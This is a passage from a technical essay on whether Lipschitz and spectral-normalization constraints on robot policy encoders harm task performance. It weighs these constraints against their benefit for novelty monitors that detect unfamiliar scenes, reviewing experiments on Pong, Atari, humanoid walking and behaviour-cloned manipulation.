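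Wang and colleagues also note that methods trained only on images were comparable at detection. Training on actions helped more with finding the part of the image responsible for the alarm. They locate that part with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to trace a score back to image regions. In one example, InFeR-DEC highlighted a closed door, while the variational autoencoder highlighted the texture of the floor.

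The test doesn't include a density score on the embedding of an ordinary DECISION policy, so we can't tell whether the bottleneck made novel inputs easier to detect or the original encoder already kept them apart. The failures also involved fairly large changes to the image. A thin cable across the path would test whether compression removes small but important details.

Wang and colleagues ran 20 trials of each kind of failure on a real robot. InFeR-DEC detected all the blacked-out cameras and blocked paths, and 90% of the sudden obstacles. So the blacked-out images didn't end up near the standard Gaussian, though in principle they could have. Knowing where the problem was also helped the robot recover. After detecting a sudden obstacle, it recovered in 17 of 18 trials when it steered away from the highlighted region, but in only 11 of 18 when it chose its move at random.

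They also checked whether the bottleneck had made the policy worse at ordinary navigation. On one task, the success rate was 0.9 with and without it. On another, adding the bottleneck lowered the rate from 0.9 to 0.8. These rates are consistent with ten runs per task, in which case the difference is one more failed run.

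## Do these constraints cost task performance?

These constraints can reduce task performance, but the effect depends on how strict they are and which part of the system they cover. In one reinforcement-learning experiment, an unconstrained policy won nearly every point at the video game Pong, while one with strict spectral normalization in every layer lost nearly every point. In another, normalizing a single layer doubled the average score across 54 games. Neither experiment used behaviour cloning, so both are only indirect evidence about the robot policies that need novelty monitors.

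A constraint can reduce task performance in three ways. It can rule out functions that the task requires. It can make those functions harder for gradient descent to find. It can also force the encoder to keep differences that the policy would do better to ignore, such as the colour of the table. Constraints also take computing time and memory, which affects performance only if the developer has to train a smaller model or stop training sooner.

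### A gripper that has to close within 2 mm

Suppose a policy outputs a gripper command between −1 (open) and 1 (closed), and x is the position of the fingers relative to a block, in millimetres. In the demonstrations, the command is −1 until x = −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. It rises by 2 over 2 mm, so the slope is 1 per mm.

If the policy's Lipschitz constant can't exceed 0.1 per mm, the same rise takes at least 20 mm. The policy closest to the demonstrations under this limit commands 0.1x between x = −10 and x = 10. It starts to close the gripper 9 mm too early and may knock the block away. At x = 1, where the gripper should be shut, the command is only 0.1.

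This problem barely shows in the average error. If the demonstrated positions are spread evenly from −100 to 100 mm, the constrained policy's mean squared error is 0.027, while a policy that always outputs 0 has an error of about 1. The remaining error falls exactly where the robot has to grasp.

How strict a limit is also depends on the units. The slope of 1 per mm is 1,000 per metre, so a limit of 10 is loose if the policy receives millimetres and very strict if it receives metres. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) illustrates this with a small classifier for the two moons dataset. With a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the classifier fitted the crescents poorly. It fitted them much better when Rosca raised the limit to 10, and also when she kept the limit at 1 but rescaled the points, which loosens the constraint too.

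The remedies for feature collapse only need to constrain the encoder, so the action head can compensate for the constraint. If the encoder outputs z = 0.1x, the action head can multiply z by 10 and clip the result to between −1 and 1. The total slope is then 1 per mm again, and the command is correct everywhere.

However, the action head also amplifies any noise that enters after the encoder. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in the embedding produces a standard deviation of 0.2 in the command during the transition, compared with 0.02 for an encoder that outputs x unchanged. Such noise can come from rounding numbers to save memory, or from a policy like InFeR that draws its embedding at random during training. Camera noise is no worse than before, because the encoder shrinks it as much as the action head amplifies it. Weight decay also discourages this solution, since each step subtracts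 ten times as much from a weight of 10 as from a weight of 1.

### Constraining every layer of the policy

In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) constrained the whole policy, from input to action. They used reinforcement learning to train policies to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there, and to play Pong from greyscale images. Their networks had no skip connections, so the constraint limited how much the policy could stretch distances but not how much it could shrink them. The experiments therefore test only how an upper bound affects performance.

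The Pong experiments compared several kinds of layers at the same overall limit. A spectrally normalized layer has a largest singular value of 1. A Cayley layer has *all* its singular values equal to 1, so it preserves every distance except for what the nonlinearity removes. A Sandwich layer puts a single bound on two matrices and the nonlinearity between them. The table gives the final score, points won minus points lost, which ranges from −21 to 21. The unconstrained policy scored 20.1.

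| Limit on the policy's Lipschitz constant | Spectral normalization | Cayley layers | Sandwich layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| 10 | −19.4 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
| 20 | −18.7 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 20.2 |

Spectral normalization does badly partly because it controls each layer separately. Suppose one layer multiplies u by 1 and v by 0.1, and the next multiplies u by 0.1 and v by 1. Both layers are at their limit of 1, but together they shrink every distance by a factor of 10. A normalized network can come close to its overall limit only if all its layers stretch the same directions. At a limit of 20, the greatest sensitivity Barbara and colleagues could find was about 6 in the normalized policies and about 12 in the Sandwich policies.

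A Sandwich layer wastes less of the limit. With a single input and no constant term, it computes

g(x) = √2·a·ψ·ReLU(√2·b·x/ψ), where a² + b² = 1 and ψ is positive.

The two factors of ψ cancel, so the slope is at most 2|ab|, which is never more than a² + b² = 1. The weight before the ReLU can be very large if the weight after it is small enough. Spectral normalization would rule out the large weight even though the layer as a whole stays within the limit.

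Lack of sensitivity doesn't fully explain the poor scores, though. At a limit of 60, the normalized policies reached a measured sensitivity of about 25 and barely won. The Sandwich policies with a limit of 20 were half as sensitive and won almost every point. Smooth policies that play Pong well therefore exist, but training with spectral normalization did not find them. It was also very slow, and the training settings were defaults for unconstrained networks, so longer training or better settings might have narrowed the gap. (The measured sensitivities are the largest values a search found, and the true ones may be higher.)

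The pendulum resembles the gripper because the best policy reverses its torque abruptly. Even so, a Sandwich policy with a limit of 4 scored −157, almost the same as the unconstrained policy's −153. A limit of 3 noticeably reduced performance.

A constraint can also improve task performance when there is delay or noise. With a delay of 0.1 seconds between measurement and action, the policy with a limit of 4 could still hold the pendulum upright, but the unconstrained policy could not. In Pong, the Sandwich policy with a limit of 10 withstood almost twice as much random image noise as the unconstrained one. A robot's cameras are noisy too, so a comparison on clean simulated images may overstate how much a constraint hurts performance.

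In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) wanted this smoothing effect when training a walking policy in simulation for a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall. The policy receives about 50 numbers, such as joint positions and speeds, and sets the torques of 12 leg joints 250 times a second. Without a constraint, it learns to change the torques faster than real motors can follow, and the robot shakes. The researchers normalized every layer of the policy and multiplied the last layer by a coefficient that limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole policy.

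In simulation, policies constrained with coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 followed the commanded speed with errors of 0.0035, 0.0037 and 0.0039, compared with 0.0037 for the unconstrained policy. These limits therefore barely affected accuracy. With a coefficient of 0.1, the policy failed to learn at all, so a developer who tightens the limit gradually may get no warning before training fails.

On the real robot, the unconstrained policy shook and could not walk. Shin and colleagues compared spectral normalization (coefficient 0.2) with two other ways of preventing this. One subtracts reward for abrupt movements, and the other penalises the policy's gradient with respect to its input. The table gives the error in following the commanded speed.

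| Command | Reward penalties | Gradient penalty | Spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | 0.0181 | 0.0155 | 0.0315 |
| Turn | 0.0120 | 0.0062 | 0.0154 |
| Walk forward while turning | 0.0229 | 0.0373 | 0.0550 |

The policy with spectral normalization had the largest error for every command. The error is the squared difference in forward speed plus the squared difference in turning speed. In the last row, the commanded speeds were 0.1 and 0.2, so a robot that stood still would have had an error of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, slightly less than the normalized policy's. Walking makes the body sway, which adds to the error even when the average speed is right. Each test lasted only five seconds, and the errors varied widely. Still, the normalized policy moved its joints more slowly than the others in all three tests, which fits the idea that the limit was too strict for the real robot.

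Little of this applies to an image encoder in a behaviour-cloned policy. The humanoid's policy processes no images, and the constraint covers the layers that produce the torques. If normalization were applied only to an encoder, the action head could reintroduce abrupt torques, which would remove both the tracking error and the protection against shaking.

The memory measurements are more likely to carry over. Training with the gradient penalty took about 19 GB of graphics memory. Spectral normalization took 12 GB, about as much as training without any constraint, and Shin and colleagues could use the memory saved to simulate twice as many robots at once. DUQ's gradient penalty should also need extra memory. After training with spectral normalization, a developer can store the normalized weights, so the policy runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

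### Constraining a value network

In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues trained value networks on images from 54 Atari video games and constrained them by normalizing only the second-to-last layer. A value network, also called a critic, estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, and the program usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. The mean score rose from 358 to 720 and the median from 119 to 178, on a scale where 100 is human performance.

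The improvement depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. These results are for Adam, a common optimizer. With RMSprop, the mean rose only from 357 to 375.

On simplified versions of four games, normalizing one or two layers improved the score, but normalizing more than half the layers of a five-layer network made it worse. Gogianu and colleagues give a plausible reason. In Pong, moving the paddle decides the point when the ball is about to arrive but hardly matters a moment earlier. The correct value estimate, like the gripper command, therefore has to change steeply between two nearly identical images.

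Looser limits removed much of the harm. In a three-layer network, normalizing every layer worked well once Gogianu and colleagues raised the limit above 1. They also cite earlier work on protecting classifiers from adversarial images, where the best limits were between 2 and 50 per layer.

They then tested whether the gains came from a smoother function or from better training steps. Normalized networks weren't consistently smoother than ordinary ones, and smoothness was only weakly related to the score. To separate the two explanations, they left the network unconstrained and divided its gradients by the product of the layers' largest singular values. This changes how the network learns without limiting what it can compute, and it reproduced the gains from spectral normalization. Scaling the gradients helped even when the product included all the hidden layers, although normalizing those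 layers stopped the network from learning. So the benefit seems to come from the training steps, and the harm from restricting the network's output.

This also means that a constraint doesn't necessarily make optimization harder. Across thousands of value networks trained with different settings, normalization widened the range of settings that worked with Adam. But Rosca reports the opposite for image generators, where normalization led to slow training when the optimizer carried over much of its previous step. She also trained two classifiers of handwritten digits with different learning rates. They reached the same accuracy, but the products of their layers' largest singular values differed, so the same limit would restrict one more than the other. A fair test of a constraint should tune the training settings separately with and without it. (Rosca is also one of the authors of the Atari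 paper, and her dissertation repeats its experiments, so it does not confirm them independently.)

The Atari networks process images, as many robot policies do. However, a value network's training targets change with its own estimates, while behaviour cloning uses a fixed set of demonstrations, so the gains from better training steps may not carry over. The harm from strict limits on every layer is more likely to carry over, because those limits restrict what the network can represent, although leaving the action head unconstrained would reduce it.

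These results have a more basic problem as evidence that spectral normalization does little harm to task performance. It was harmless or helpful when it covered one or two layers or had a loose limit, and neither is enough to guarantee that a network preserves distances. Most of the settings that did little harm therefore do not rule out feature collapse.

### Constraining only the encoder

In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) constrained only one part of the policy, an encoder that reads the robot's recent states and actions and summarises how its body is responding. The policy can use this summary to adapt if, for example, the robot carries a heavier load. They trained the policies by reinforcement learning on simulated robots, including the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant.

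They prove that a bound on the reward lost under changed physics increases with the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Taken alone, this result favours collapse, because an encoder that gives every history the same embedding has a constant of 0. They recognise this and use a contrastive loss that pairs histories recorded under the same physics.

They also tried spectral normalization of the encoder in place of the contrastive loss. The table compares the rewards with those of a version that has neither, the closest to an unconstrained baseline. Joint damping is the joints' resistance to movement.

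| Robot and condition | Neither | Spectral normalization | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, familiar physics | 2,462 | 4,384 | 4,884 |
| Walker2d, 2.2 times the joint damping | 4,708 | 4,677 | 5,349 |
| Walker2d, one motor disabled | 238 | 335 | 952 |
| Ant, familiar physics | 2,888 | 5,538 | 5,184 |
| Ant, 2.2 times the joint damping | 3,602 | 2,612 | 4,789 |
| Ant, one motor disabled | 729 | 248 | 1,003 |

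Under familiar physics, normalizing the encoder raised the reward substantially for both robots. Under altered physics, it made little difference to Walker2d and lowered Ant's reward. (The rows for familiar physics average over five random combinations of mass, friction and other properties, so they aren't directly comparable with the rows below them.) Xu, Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower reward under altered physics to the lack of structure in the embeddings, since spectral normalization limits distances without arranging histories by their physics.

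The comparison doesn't measure how reward varies with the Lipschitz constant. The paper claims that spectral normalization keeps the constant in its theorem at or below 1, but this doesn't follow from how the theorem defines the constant. The theorem measures the difference between two sets of histories by how little they overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, while spectral normalization controls Euclidean distance. Two sets that don't overlap differ by 1 on the theorem's scale, but if they lie 10 units apart in Euclidean distance, their embeddings can also be up to 10 apart, so the constant can be 10.

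On a third robot, HalfCheetah, the contrastive method received a reward of 5,799 under familiar physics, while a competing method whose encoder learns from the true physical properties during training received 6,636. Xu, Zhou and colleagues suspect that smoothing suppressed the abrupt forces this robot needs to run fast. That may be part of the reason, but adding the contrastive loss raised the reward from 5,128 to 5,799. The competing method's access to the true physical properties could also explain the gap.

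This study is the closest match to the remedies for feature collapse, because the layers that output the action were unconstrained. Its encoder has a simpler task than an image encoder, though, since it processes a short record of states and actions and doesn't have to extract the relevant parts of an image. In image classification, which does require this, Behrmann and colleagues' stricter limits raised the error by about two percentage points.

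Behaviour-cloned policies have mostly performed better, or about as well, with losses that reshape the embedding, such as clustering-based pretraining, dispersion, alignment with a frozen vision model and InFeR's bottleneck. But these losses don't set a minimum distance between embeddings, so we can't infer from these results how such a minimum would affect task performance.

### Should the policy notice the colour of the table?

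The strongest objection to preserving distances is that a good policy should merge some novel scenes with familiar ones. A robot that learned to pick up a bowl from a brown table should also be able to pick it up from a green one, and the surest way to achieve this is for the encoder to give both scenes the same embedding.

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) trains encoders to do this on purpose. The method relies on the order in which demonstrations were recorded, since conditions such as lighting often change over days or months. A detector checks the sequence of embeddings for such changes, and training adjusts the encoder until the detector finds none.

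The detector works as follows:

1. For each embedding so far, compute the distance to its nearest neighbour.
2. Rank the newest embedding by the share of embeddings with a smaller distance. If 99 images show a brown table and the hundredth shows a green one, its distance may exceed all the others, which gives it a rank of at least 0.99.
3. Bet against the ranks being random. If the data come from a single unchanging source, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and no betting strategy can expect to make money. After a change, high ranks can become more common, and a suitable strategy wins.
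4. Report a change if the bettor's capital grows by a chosen factor. With a factor of 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/20.

For example, a bettor could always stake half the capital, at even odds, on the next rank being above 0.5. Each win multiplies the capital by 1.5, so eight wins in a row multiply it by 25.6 and trigger the alarm. If the data doesn't change, the probability of eight wins in a row is 1/256.

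Ranks change in discrete steps as embeddings move, so they have no useful gradient. Majumdar replaces the minimum and the ranking with smooth approximations, then adds the bettor's average capital to the behaviour-cloning loss. The encoder can lower this term by mixing the embeddings of green tables with those of brown ones, as long as the policy can still reproduce the demonstrated actions.

Majumdar tested the idea on a simulated task with three slightly different combinations of table and bowl colours, each used in a third of the demonstrations. When the colours changed, the detector reacted strongly to the raw images and just as clearly to the embeddings of a policy trained by ordinary behaviour cloning, so that policy had kept the colour information even though it was irrelevant to the task. With the new loss, the embeddings looked as if they came from a single unchanging source.

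The ordinary policy worked on tables similar to those in the demonstrations but failed on tables with very different colours. Majumdar reports that the policy trained with the new loss generalised to those tables. Preserving colour differences that the policy didn't need therefore hurt performance in this task.

The action head could ignore the colour, but the toy policy shows why it might not learn to. Let u be the position of the bowl and v the colour of the table, and suppose v equals u in every demonstration. The correct action is u. If the encoder passes on both numbers and the action head's two weights start at 0, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at 0.5 each. On a new table with u = 1 and v = 3, the policy then outputs 2 instead of 1. If the encoder drops v, the only way to fit the demonstrations is to give u a weight of 1, and the policy works on every table. A strict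 lower bound on distances rules out an encoder that drops v.

Invariance, like expressiveness, is still possible under a loose constraint. But a constraint strict enough to prevent feature collapse, and so guarantee that the encoder keeps information about a spatula, also prevents it from discarding colour.

But this objection applies only to changes that occur in the demonstrations, because Majumdar's loss trains the encoder to ignore only those. No towel demonstration shows a spatula on the towel, so the loss would not train the encoder to ignore one. A policy can therefore ignore table colours and still represent foreign objects, which is what a developer would want from both the policy and its monitor. A constraint on pixel distances can't distinguish between these two kinds of change.

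Like InFeR's compression, the method can hide a change that was harmless in the demonstrations but later signals danger. For instance, if some demonstrations used a darker table, the encoder learns to ignore darkness and may then ignore the dark patch left by a spill. A density score on these embeddings would stay low while the bowl slides on the wet surface.

Majumdar's result is also weak evidence on whether ordinary policies suffer from feature collapse, because all three colour combinations were in the training data. The detector's reaction shows that behaviour cloning doesn't always remove irrelevant variation among familiar scenes, but not where the policy would embed a colour it had never seen.

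### A separate encoder for the monitor

One way to address all these drawbacks is to leave the policy unconstrained and give the monitor its own encoder. The policy can then represent brown and green tables the same way while the monitor's encoder distinguishes them. Constraints on the monitor's encoder can affect the robot's actions only through the alarms.

A second encoder for the monitor adds little computation to a large policy. If a VLA has 7 billion parameters, an encoder with 100 million adds about 1.4% more, and the two can run at the same time. For a small policy whose own encoder has 100 million parameters, the second encoder could nearly double the computation. The monitor's encoder must also cover every input that could go wrong. An image encoder can't detect a false gripper report, for example, so the monitor would need a separate score for the robot's state.

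However, a separate encoder only moves the conflict between invariance and novelty detection from the policy to the monitor. If the second encoder distinguishes table colours, the monitor may raise an alarm at every new table, including those on which the policy works well. The developer then has to train the monitor to ignore harmless changes, which is the same problem that made training the policy difficult. If stopping is safe, the advantage is that a mistake now causes an unnecessary stop rather than a failed grasp.

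The larger drawback of computing a density score on another network's embedding is that it measures only whether the scene is unfamiliar to that network, not whether the policy's action head is receiving unfamiliar input. Scores from the two embeddings can disagree in either direction. In Agia and colleagues' box-closing task, the policy's own encoder responded to altered boxes sooner than two general-purpose encoders did, but it missed most of the failures with familiar boxes, which the other two caught.

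Running both scores recovers some of the lost information. If only the policy's embedding is unusual, the policy may be reacting to a detail that the other encoder ignores. If only the separate embedding is unusual, the policy has treated a novel scene as familiar. This happens both when the policy rightly ignores a green table and when it wrongly ignores a spatula. The two scores cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because the difference lies in what the robot should do.

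The developer could save the scenes in which only the separate encoder's score was high and have someone later mark those that need a different action. New demonstrations of the marked scenes would give the policy a training signal to represent the difference, as in the toy model where thicker towels needed a different motion. This uses the separate encoder to find gaps in the training data, but it helps only after the robot has encountered a scene at least once.

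Using two scores also produces more false alarms. If each has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and either one can stop the robot, the combined rate can reach 10%. To keep the combined rate at 5%, the developer can allow each score 2.5%. If each threshold is set at the highest calibration score, this requires at least 39 successful rollouts instead of 19, and both scores can use the same 39.
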